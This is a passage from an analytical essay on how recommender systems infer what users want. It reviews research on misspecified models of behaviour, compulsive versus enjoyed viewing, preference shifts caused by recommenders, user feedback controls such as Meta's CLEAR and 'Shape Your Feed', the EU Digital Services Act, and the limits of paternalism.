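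The program often did well when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree. That is encouraging, since no designer will have an exact model of a user's impulses. But in these tests Chan and colleagues told the program which type of bias to expect, whereas a recommender's designers may not know whether a man's late-night viewing is a lapse or a treat.

A model can also be wrong about which options someone considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because he never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. It would make this mistake even if it could represent every possible taste in peanuts.

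In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that such errors often did no harm, with a median loss of zero for every type they tested. The worst type could occasionally cause very large losses, and in the extreme case leads the robot towards the opposite of the person's true preference. Feeds are vulnerable to this type of error because users choose only among the posts they notice.

### How accurate the model of behaviour has to be

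No model of behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in it produces only a small error in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it does under certain assumptions:

average squared error in preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

The error in the model of behaviour is how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how quickly the observed behaviour becomes less likely as the assumed preferences move away from the best fit.

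Suppose preferences lie on a scale from 0 to 1, c is 4 and the model's error is 0.02. The average squared error in the inferred preferences is then at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most 0.1. If people with different preferences behave almost alike and c is only 0.04, the same model could produce a typical error of 1, the full width of the scale. Because the bound is on the squared error, designers must cut the model's error to a quarter to halve the typical error the bound allows.

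One of the proof's two main assumptions is that, given the right model of how a person acts, a single set of preferences fits their behaviour best. Hong and colleagues admit that this assumption is strong and make it to study a separate problem.

The other assumption, strong log-concavity, rules out reversals. As someone's liking for chocolate grows, they can switch from vanilla to chocolate but not back. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this rule, because moving up is best when a reward is small or large but not in between. Political posts may break it too, since a politician's fans and enemies both click on posts about him while people who don't care scroll past. Clicking would then fall and rise again as liking increases.

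Without the rule against reversals, a bias that affects very few options can cause a large error. Suppose a diner can choose any level of spiciness from 0 to 1. He likes the mildest food, but a bias makes him wildly overrate a very narrow range of levels around 1. He chooses 1, and a program infers that he loves hot food. Because the range is so narrow, the program's model of his behaviour is right almost everywhere, and its measured error can be arbitrarily small. But its estimate of his taste is wrong by almost the full width of the scale.

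Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to occur in exactly the choices the program observed. That is reasonable for a diner, but less so for a recommender, because it influences the choices it observes. A system that looks for whatever keeps people watching may collect most of its data on items that trigger viewers' biases.

They found no such failures in their experiments. In grid-based navigation tasks and a game about landing a spacecraft, the estimated goals became more accurate as the model of behaviour improved. This was also true when they used data from 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. But the researchers could check the estimates because they had set the goal of the game themselves, whereas a company has no known correct answer to compare with its estimates of what users want.

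Other theoretical work gives less reason for hope. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild departures from a model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. These results are compatible with the bound, which applies only where its assumptions hold, but they mean that a better model of behaviour won't reliably give a better estimate of what people want.

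### Ten diet videos

The claim that the data are enough assumes that one set of preferences fits them best, and this assumption is a serious problem. If an app shows a woman ten diet videos and she watches them all, two explanations fit her behavior equally well.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she behaves | Chance that she watches each video | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | To see diet videos | Watches what she wants to see | 95% | More diet videos |
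| Compulsion | Not to see them | Can't stop once one appears | 95% | No diet videos |

Under either explanation, the chance that she watches all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. By Bayes' rule,

odds of enjoyment afterwards = odds of enjoyment before × (0.60 / 0.60)

so the odds stay the same. They would also stay the same after a thousand videos. If the company began 90 per cent sure that she enjoyed diet videos, it would remain 90 per cent sure however many she watched.

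Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a set of preferences plus a "planner", which turns preferences into behaviour. Any preferences are compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the preferences are. The proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

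When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work when inferring what people want from their behaviour. If we reverse someone's preferences and also assume that they pursue the opposite of what they want, we predict exactly the same behaviour, and the description is hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as they do.

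A system that acts on its guess about a user's preferences could do severe harm. Without assumptions about the planner, the observed behaviour is always consistent with some preferences under which the system's choices are at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

One objection is that nobody seriously believes that people always do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge that the simplicity of an explanation depends on the language used to describe it. These are good reasons not to worry about misreading most ordinary purchases, such as socks. But compulsion and enjoyment are both realistic explanations for watching diet videos.

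Her other behaviour might help show whether she enjoys what she watches. If she also mutes several dieting accounts, enjoyment seems less likely. But we can only conclude this if we assume that people mute what they don't want, and that muting is more deliberate than watching. Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims normative assumptions, and show that observations of behaviour alone cannot establish them. People make these assumptions all the time, and often agree about when a friend is acting against her own interests. The assumption about muting seems sound to me, but a designer has to supply it.

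Greater expressiveness can therefore make a model less certain. A model that assumes people watch what they like implies that she likes the ten videos, whereas one that allows for compulsion leaves both explanations possible. The added uncertainty is an improvement if the recommender responds cautiously, for example by showing fewer diet videos or asking her about them, but not if it goes with whichever explanation its designers initially thought more likely.

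*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) reaches a similar result for recommenders that allow hidden circumstances to affect preferences. If two such models predict the same interactions, they cannot be told apart with any amount of data. The paper proposes restricting which models are allowed, while letting preferences vary with circumstances. A useful model may therefore need to allow a broad range of preferences but strictly limit how they are linked to behaviour.

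### Exploiting a user's weaknesses

Even if a company could separate what its users want from what they can't resist, it might not use the information to help them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) illustrates this with a toy video recommender.

Each day the recommender picks one of 1,000 randomly generated videos for a user. Every video has five features related to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five related to irrationality, such as cliffhangers. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1. The user has five matching numbers for her tastes and five for her susceptibility to tricks. Let ΔR be the distance between the video and her tastes, and Δp the distance between the video's tricks and her weaknesses. Then

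chance that she watches to the end = e^(−ΔR² − Δp²)

value to her of watching = 10 − 100 × ΔR²

Anything else she might do with the time is worth 0. A trick that matches her weaknesses makes her more likely to keep watching but adds no value. Two invented videos illustrate the conflict between keeping her watching and giving her something of value.

| Video | ΔR² | Δp² | Chance that she finishes it | Value to her |
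|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to her tastes, tricks that don't work on her | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | +5 |
| Further from her tastes, tricks that do | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A recommender that maximises finished videos will choose the second one, even with perfect information about her tastes.

Gorman and Armstrong compared five recommenders on 150 simulated users. Four tried to maximise the number of videos the user finished, and each started with different information about her: nothing, only her preferences, only her weaknesses, or both. The fifth had full information and always chose the video she would prefer.

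The recommender that had both kinds of information and maximised the number of videos finished got users to finish about 77 per cent of videos, at an average value to the user of about −2.4. The one that served users' preferences got them to finish about 46 per cent, at an average value of about +3. The harmful recommender did not misjudge what users wanted, so a more expressive preference model would not have improved it. It did harm because it ranked videos by the chance that users would finish them.

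Users of the other recommenders were also worse off than if they had done something else. The recommender that started with only users' preferences did the least harm. It recommended well-matched videos at first, but its choices got worse for users as it learned their weaknesses. The one that started with only users' weaknesses exploited them from the beginning, then improved as it learned what users liked. These two had equal completion rates, so a company that looked only at completion could not have told which was worse for users.

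The sizes of these effects depend on the chosen formulas. The simulated user also never gives up on the recommender, whereas the user in the two-self model stops opening the app if she expects it to leave her worse off. But for completion and value to conflict, there only need to be tricks that hold people's attention without giving them anything they want. Gorman and Armstrong mention a similar result from a real experiment, in which people clicked more because they had trouble finding what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would have made this problem worse.

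They conclude that it is safer for a system to learn preferences directly than to learn people's biases and work backwards from behaviour. This seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' call for better models of bias. I think both are partly right, because a recommender that detects a user's weakness for cliffhangers can use that knowledge either to discount the viewing they cause or to show her more of them. A company can't prevent the second use by leaving biases out of its model, since a large network trained to predict viewing will learn what holds people's attention even if nobody labels it a weakness.

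### Preferences that change under recommendation

The toy recommender's users have fixed tastes, but real recommendations can change what people want. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways this might happen to Alice, who dislikes sport but keeps getting sports videos. She may come to like sport because it becomes familiar (mere exposure). She may like it more or less depending on whether the videos are better or worse than she expected (operant conditioning). Or her feelings may return to where they started (hedonic adaptation).

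Repetition has opposite effects in different experiments. In one that Curmei and colleagues review, each extra exposure to a product's shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people who looked at paintings for three 15-second periods enjoyed them about 12 points less on a 100-point scale. So a model that lets preferences change can still predict the wrong change.

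*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a study at Facebook, examines what happens when a recommender and its users keep adjusting to each other. It assumes that people become slightly fonder of things they are already inclined to like and cooler towards the rest. With one of the simulation settings, when the system predicts a 62 per cent chance that a user will like a video, the true chance is about 79 per cent. The system raises its estimate in response, but by the time it predicts 73 per cent, the true chance is about 85 per cent.

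The user's preference keeps moving further as the system adjusts to it. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that in their model this process has no stable end point. In their simulations, users moved towards being certain to like or certain to dislike each item. When users were inclined towards a problematic kind of content, it took up a growing share of their recommendations, even when it made up only 0.1 per cent of the catalogue. The recommendations moved towards this content through ordinary items that resembled it.

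These results follow from an assumption about how preferences drift, which may be wrong over long periods. Curmei and colleagues doubt any model in which someone ends up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, and note that audits of real systems have not found the strong effects such theories predict.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They identified users for whom more than a quarter of the videos shown in a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. This group saw progressively less of this content than an equally large control group did, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

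The rise suggests that the recommender had been showing these users more borderline videos than they wanted, although greater variety alone might have caused the same rise. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's tastes had changed. The remedy was a simple rule for lowering certain scores, so it did not require a more expressive model.

### Predicting and penalising changes in preference

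Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies predict how a new recommender will change people before they release it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on past feeds and choices to estimate how users' preferences change over time.
2. Simulate how preferences would change under the new recommender.
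3. Compare the result with changes that seem safe. One benchmark is the user's initial preferences, and another is the preferences she would develop if the system showed her random items.
4. Train the recommender to choose items that score well by her current preferences and by both benchmarks.

The test used simulated users, so that the estimates could be checked against true preferences. The users' choices were designed to be more predictable for some tastes than for others, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users towards the more predictable tastes. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximise engagement over a longer period. The table shows how the chosen items scored, and higher is better.

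| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender achieved 31 per cent more engagement than the short-term one but did worse by both benchmarks. It pushed users away from their initial tastes and concentrated them in one region. With the penalty, it had the highest total. Planning ahead therefore made the outcome worse only when the objective left out the recommender's effect on users' tastes.

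The long-term recommender's engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that few companies would willingly accept. The penalised recommenders' high totals show that the training worked, since they were trained to maximise that same total, but not that users would be better off.

The benchmarks are debatable too. Earlier recommendations may have shaped a user's initial preferences, and a random feed is not a natural way to form tastes. If a recommender introduced someone to opera and she came to love it, the method might count this as a change to avoid. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

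A real company would not know its users' true preferences, so the team repeated the evaluation using preferences a model had estimated from behaviour. The penalised long-term recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But when the team also trained the recommenders on choices simulated by that model, the unpenalised one's estimated total was 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. A company that relied on the estimates would have chosen the better system but badly underestimated the harm done by the worse one.

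The method has not solved the problem of the ten diet videos either. It infers preferences from choices using the rule that people tend to choose what they currently prefer. The team found that the method tolerated some error in this rule. But if users watch compulsively, the method will record the compulsion as a preference and may then protect it from change. All of these results come from simulated users in a setting designed to reward manipulation, so they show that the danger is possible and that a penalty can reduce it, but not how often real recommenders shift people's preferences.

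### When a more expressive model helps

A more expressive model would probably help the woman recovering from anorexia whose recommender barely distinguishes recovery videos from weight-loss videos. Part of the harm is that a model that can't separate them can't show her only recovery videos. She also provides useful evidence of what she wants by following recovery accounts and blocking weight-loss accounts. Designers can reasonably assume that blocking is a better guide to her wishes than a few seconds of watching.

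The recommender would also have to rank videos by the new estimate of what she wants. If the company trained the same model to maximise viewing time, the model might learn to distinguish the two kinds of video and show her more of the harmful kind because those videos held her attention longer. In that case she would be safer with the cruder model.

Her wishes will also change as she recovers. A year later she may want to watch cookery or running videos that would once have upset her. If the model treats her old blocks as permanent, it will become inaccurate, but if it loosens them whenever she lingers on a video, it could lead her back to the videos she was avoiding. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as evidence that she has changed her mind, and a deliberate request is much better evidence than lingering.

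The teenager who watches dieting videos and never complains is harder to help. A more expressive model could represent her distress, but her record might look the same as that of someone who enjoys the videos. Until the company has other evidence about her, making the model more expressive would help less than lowering the scores of dieting videos for users who have been seeing a lot of them, as Facebook did with borderline nudity in its experiment.

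## Better evidence of what users want, and its limits

A company needs evidence other than viewing time to learn whether the teenager who never complains about dieting videos enjoys them. It can ask her about the videos, give her a button to refuse them, check whether she still comes back months later, or let her write down what she wants. Since the start of 2026, companies have published live tests relevant to each of these methods.

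### Asking about videos

Most users never answer a survey, so a platform trains a model to predict how each user would answer about each video and adds that prediction to the video's ranking score. Meta did this with its survey about Facebook Reels and reports that the new model also brings up more niche videos.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar change on a short-video platform. In a seven-day test, users gave more satisfied answers, watched for longer and came back more often. The paper presents this as sustained value, but a week is too short to show that, because early gains can reverse, as they did with Facebook's extra notifications.

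Survey answers can be biased too. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tests a correction for bias in satisfaction data and reports further small gains over seven days. The gains were in retention, viewing time, likes and other behaviour, so the test doesn't show whether the corrected data are closer to what users would say.

*MTRec* (2025) tries to infer users' satisfaction without asking them. Its method can learn from the same data that trains the recommender, and the paper presents a rise of about 7 per cent in viewing time during a live test as a success. Neither the data nor the test could distinguish a teenager's enjoyment from compulsion.

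### "Not interested" buttons

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommenders, found that participants used "not interested" more than any other explicit control. Twenty-one reported using it, while only three had chosen topics from a list.

But people rarely press such buttons. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined about 7,600 users and found that 60 per cent had reported at most one in 1,000 videos they saw. At that rate, someone who watches 100 videos a day would press a button at most once every ten days. The data therefore contain no complaint about most unwanted videos.

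A press is also vague. A man who rejects a clip of a football manager swearing at a referee may be tired of football, of that manager or of swearing. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe Meta's attempt to find out which. A language model reads the post and writes buttons with specific reasons. The system keeps a written profile of each user's stated likes and dislikes, and a smaller language model scores how well each candidate post fits it. The system drops posts that clash with the profile and ranks the rest by

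final score = α × fit with stated preferences + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The company chooses α between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the profile doesn't affect the order of the remaining posts.

Meta tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. Dislikes fell by 2.74 per cent and dismissals of posts by 1.70 per cent. Another group got the new buttons without the new ranking. They clicked more, but their dislikes and dismissals did not change significantly, so the more precise buttons did little unless the ranking used people's answers.

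Meta's ordinary ranking system had learned little from the old buttons. It predicted how likely a user was to press "Show Less" on each post, and the 90th percentile of these predictions was about the same for posts that fitted users' stated preferences (0.208) as for posts that clashed with them (0.199). Language models judged which posts fitted, and they agreed with human reviewers 96 per cent of the time in a separate check.

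As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, people who rarely use the controls mostly get the ordinary ranking. That includes the teenager who never complains.

### Return visits

Platforms can observe return visits even from users who never give explicit feedback. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal and co-authors, 2024) proposes a way to infer what users value from these visits. It assumes that an impulsive pleasure raises the chance of a return visit only briefly, while something of real value has a lasting effect. The method estimates both effects from the timing of visits.

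Suppose a cliffhanger adds half a visit a day at first, and this effect halves every day. A good cookery lesson adds only a tenth of a visit a day at first, but its effect takes 30 days to halve. After one day, the cliffhanger is still adding more visits, at 0.25 a day against 0.10. But in the long run it adds about 0.7 visits in total, while the lesson adds about 4.3. A platform that only checked who came back the next day would choose the cliffhanger.

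Agarwal and co-authors tested their method on synthetic data. The closest field evidence comes from *SaFRO* (2026), which tested a ranking designed around satisfaction on 10 per cent of search traffic at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, for 60 days. Compared with a ranking trained for engagement, it kept improving retention throughout the test, and people rephrased their searches less often. However, people who search have already typed what they are looking for, so the result may not carry over to a feed.

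Return visits can overstate or understate how much a user values an app. Someone may open an app every night for years to look at an ex-partner's photographs and wish each time that she hadn't. Her habit fades slowly, so the method would count it as value. A dating app that finds someone a partner gives him what he wanted, but he then stops using it, so the method may undercount its value.

### Instructions in plain language

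Users can express more in a sentence than by pressing a button. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Meta system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which shows people a list of their inferred interests. A language model proposes interests from recent activity, and the system keeps those supported by at least three past events. Users can remove an interest or add one in their own words, and later inferences can't undo these edits. If someone adds painting, the system fetches painting videos, raises their scores and can reserve a few top positions for them.

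In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5 per cent of the displayed interests as accurate. For 41 per cent of the interests they rejected, they said they had viewed such content without being interested in it. Requiring three supporting events can't catch this mistake, because it comes from relying on the viewing record.

On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6 per cent of the interests they added. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. In a randomised test that removed parts of the system one after another, the full system added 33.5 percentage points. Removing an interest is harder, because some videos on suppressed interests get past the filter. Meta tested an extra step that lowered the scores of similar videos, but it reduced the same-day reappearance of suppressed interests by only 11.8 per cent.

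People liked 11.55 per cent of the videos they had asked for, compared with 9.90 per cent of their other recommendations, and gave more than twice as many positive control taps for each negative one. But they skipped the requested videos slightly more often and spent 10 per cent less time on each. A system that ranked by viewing time alone would tend to rank these videos lower.

This comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the videos may explain part of the result. A language model classified about 13 per cent of the sampled videos as off topic, and users would skip such videos more often. Some users may also have pressed "like" to teach the system about an interest they had just added.

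CLEAR could also help someone who wants a little news about a war and then no more, because it counts how much a user has recently seen about each interest and holds back more videos about that interest when the count is high. In a six-day test, faster counting and adjusted limits led to a 15.4 per cent drop in Meta's measure of days on which one interest flooded a feed.

Written instructions still depend on people knowing what they want and being able to say it. How people are asked probably matters too, but *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building a news recommender, reports finding no good evidence about which ways of asking for preferences work best.

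### Asking what people want to want

The man who watches street fights in bed wants the next clip but wishes he didn't want it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called wanting something like the clip a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they learn from behaviour that reveals little about those desires.

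A platform could ask about these desires directly. It might show the man the interests it has inferred, ask which he would like to have in a year, and raise or lower their scores to match. Brown argues on philosophical grounds for giving users explanations and control, but does not test such a question in a live feed.

The answers would need careful interpretation. Brown notes that people sometimes form a preference only when asked about it, as when a colleague's question leads an unhappy lawyer to realise that she wants to paint. The wording of a platform's question could therefore influence the desire the platform was trying to discover. Second-order desires can also be harmful. A woman with anorexia may want to stop wanting food, and a system that acted on this desire would show her the videos that make her worse.

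Researchers have proposed correcting preferences by estimating what people would want if they had full information, by excluding choices made under addiction, or by asking people which desires they want to have. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that each correction requires a judgement that preference data can't supply, such as what counts as addiction. The paper proposes that systems represent people's values together with the reasons for them, but describes this approach as still mostly theoretical.

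### The burden of steering

Many people already steer their feeds through ordinary behaviour. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* identified nine kinds of behaviour that participants deliberately used to influence recommendations without touching an explicit control. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead a user must think for such steering to be worthwhile.

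The model extends the two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues. A reflective self decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive self decides how long to stay. In one example, a woman works while listening to music from a recommender that maximises listening time. Calm music suits her best, but songs by her favourite singer distract her and keep her listening for longer.

Suppose that the singer holds her attention for 20 minutes and calm music for 10. The system will favour the singer unless she refuses more than half of those recommendations. Let calm music be worth B to her each time and the singer's songs be worth A, which is less. If she accepts everything, she gets A every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and B every time afterwards. She values each step at a fraction γ of the step before, so refusing is worthwhile only if γ × B is greater than A. Shirali restates this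 as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account:

horizon needed > B / (B − A)

This condition applies when the default feed strongly favours people who want the singer. If enough listeners want calm music, the system offers it from the start, so the user needs no special foresight.

Now give her a button that costs her a small effort, c, and tells the system she doesn't want this kind of item. Because the button reveals what she wants, she no longer has to refuse every one of the singer's songs to make the point. The condition becomes

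horizon needed > (B − (A × 10/20 − c)) / (B − A)

where 10/20 is the ratio of the two listening times. The table uses made-up values, with calm music worth 10 and the button costing 1.

| Value of the singer's songs | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 12.5 |

Steering takes the most foresight when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one. The user also loses the least from each lapse in that case, but small losses add up when they happen every working day.

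This theoretical result assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the system knows how each type of user behaves, and that the reflective self has full control over whether to open an item. Someone who can't resist opening diet videos doesn't have that control, so the formula may understate how hard it is for her to steer the system.

A platform that treats every click as a personal preference will misjudge users who click to change what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to change other people's feeds. In their model, a mainstream group can help a minority by engaging with niche items that the system would otherwise overlook. If the group does this too much, the system starts to misclassify its members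 as part of the minority. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, such a campaign improved recommendations for the targeted readers, but it involved 80 per cent of the users who mainly read popular books.

### Ranking with an estimate of harm

A company can also estimate harm separately from preferences and use both in its ranking. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show why simply subtracting a penalty for harm may achieve nothing. In their model the platform never recommends harmful items. The user either accepts a recommendation or looks for something herself, and some of what she might find is harmful:

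chance of harm = chance that she rejects the recommendations × harmful share of what she would choose herself

The platform maximises the chance of a click minus λ times the chance of harm, where λ is the weight on harm. If a user's tastes are fixed, the harmful share is fixed too, so the platform can reduce harm only by getting the user to accept more recommendations. The ranking that maximises clicks is therefore best however large λ is.

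The result changes if people come to like the kinds of things they consume. Suppose a platform can recommend strict fitness videos or cooking videos to a woman who sometimes looks for extreme diets.

| Recommendation | Chance that she accepts | Chance of harm if 30% of her own choices stay harmful | Harmful share after her tastes shift | Chance of harm after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict fitness | 80% | 6% | 40% | 8% |
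| Cookery | 70% | 9% | 15% | 4.5% |

Cookery videos lead to less harm in the end than fitness videos, which move the user towards extreme diets. But if the platform assumes that her tastes are fixed, fitness videos look safer because she accepts them more often.

The proposed method works out where a user's tastes would settle under a given ranking, then adjusts the ranking to improve the result at that point. A simpler method alternates between updating its estimate of the user's tastes and choosing the best ranking for them. Chee and colleagues prove that the simpler method can do arbitrarily badly, because it treats tastes as fixed each time it chooses a ranking and so ignores the penalty.

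They tested the method on five film genres, using real ratings to set 100 users' initial tastes. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for something such as violence or profanity. Compared with a ranking that assumed fixed tastes, the method reduced the chance of harm by about 15 to 31 per cent, depending on the genre, and increased clicks in all five. The paper's headline improvement of up to 77 per cent is in the combined objective, relative to random recommendations.

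These gains depend on the assumed formula for how tastes change, and experiments on repeated exposure have found effects in both directions. The test was a simulation with no real viewers. Someone must also decide which items are harmful before the method can avoid leading people towards them, and most adults can watch a violent film without coming to harm.

A recommender could also make no suggestion when it isn't confident of helping. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) studies this idea with simulated travellers. The system suggests a restaurant across town only if the probability that the meal will be worth the trip exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it can suggest somewhere closer or nothing. A feed that followed this rule would sometimes end, and a company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to allow that.

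### The European option to leave profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, lets people avoid personalised ranking on the largest platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A platform could order posts by date or overall popularity instead. The Act also requires online platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations. The largest platforms must assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to elections, children and mental well-being.

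There is little evidence about who uses such options or what effect they have. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* turned off personalisation less often than they pressed "not interested", but the study did not test the European rule. The American experiments with chronological feeds found no significant effect on feelings about the political parties. However, they assigned the feeds at random, and people who choose an unprofiled feed may have a particular reason to want one.

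The option would give limited protection to a woman recovering from anorexia. It should stop the platform from recommending weight-loss videos because of what she used to watch. But a chronological feed would still include weight-loss posts by friends, and a feed of popular posts could include them when they were widely viewed. She would also lose any help that personalisation gave her in finding recovery videos. A recommender that reliably applied her blocks would serve her better than either feed.

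### When people want what harms them

Better evidence of what users want can't prevent harm when users really want things that hurt themselves or others. Overriding someone's choice for their own good is called paternalism, and overriding it to protect other people needs a different justification.

A reader might think about what news he wants and choose only hostile partisan posts, which he enjoys even though he knows they exaggerate. The case for giving him what he wants is that he is an adult reading legal material, and that a company gains power over public debate if it decides how much political anger is acceptable. The company might judge one party's anger more harshly than the other's, or claim to be protecting users when it is protecting its revenue.

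The first argument against showing him what he wants is that his preferences don't take account of the interests of the people he is angry at, so even a perfect estimate of his preferences would leave those interests out. His own hostility may hardly matter, but the same ranking rule can affect millions of readers, and the experiment on X suggests that seeing more hostile posts makes people slightly colder towards the other party. A platform could begin by choosing the less hostile post whenever he wants two equally, as in one version of the simulated Twitter feed. Any stronger rule would give him less of what he wants, and the company would have to justify that by the benefit to others.

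A platform can stop recommending hostile posts without banning them, and users can still subscribe to the authors. This is milder than a ban, but less mild than it sounds, because few people will find a post that no recommender promotes.

Extreme dieting content mainly harms the person who asks for it, so the objection to paternalism applies more directly. But an illness may be causing the request, and a company that shows the content anyway is judging that the request deserves the same weight as any other. Meta does not automatically grant every request made through CLEAR, since it applies the same policy checks to interests that users type as to those it infers.

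Overriding her request has drawbacks. The company may mistake a boxer losing weight before a fight for someone who is ill, or hide recovery posts along with the harmful ones. She may also look elsewhere and find something worse, as in Chee and colleagues' model, so what the platform offers in place of the videos matters. But granting her request can affect other people too. Collaborative filtering may recommend the videos to people with similar histories, some of whom are trying to recover. The company could reduce this risk by not using her viewing of these videos to make recommendations to others.

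Whether a recommender system misjudges a patient who insists on an unproven cure depends on what he believes about it. If he wants it because a clinic told him it works, accurate information may change his mind, and a system that recommends it has misjudged his reflective preference. But he may know that the chance of benefit is tiny and want to try it because every other treatment has failed. In that case the system has judged his preference correctly, and his choice may even be reasonable if the cure is cheap and unlikely to hurt him.

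A medical recommender can respect that preference without misrepresenting the evidence. It can record that he values a small chance of survival very highly, state that no good study supports the cure, and decline to recommend it. Doctors generally accept that a competent patient may refuse a treatment, but not that he may demand one. If he is dying and has no other options, that distinction may seem harsh to him, and the main arguments for discouraging him are the money and time he would lose. The case for overriding him is much stronger if he has infectious tuberculosis and wants the cure instead of antibiotics, because he could infect the people he lives with.
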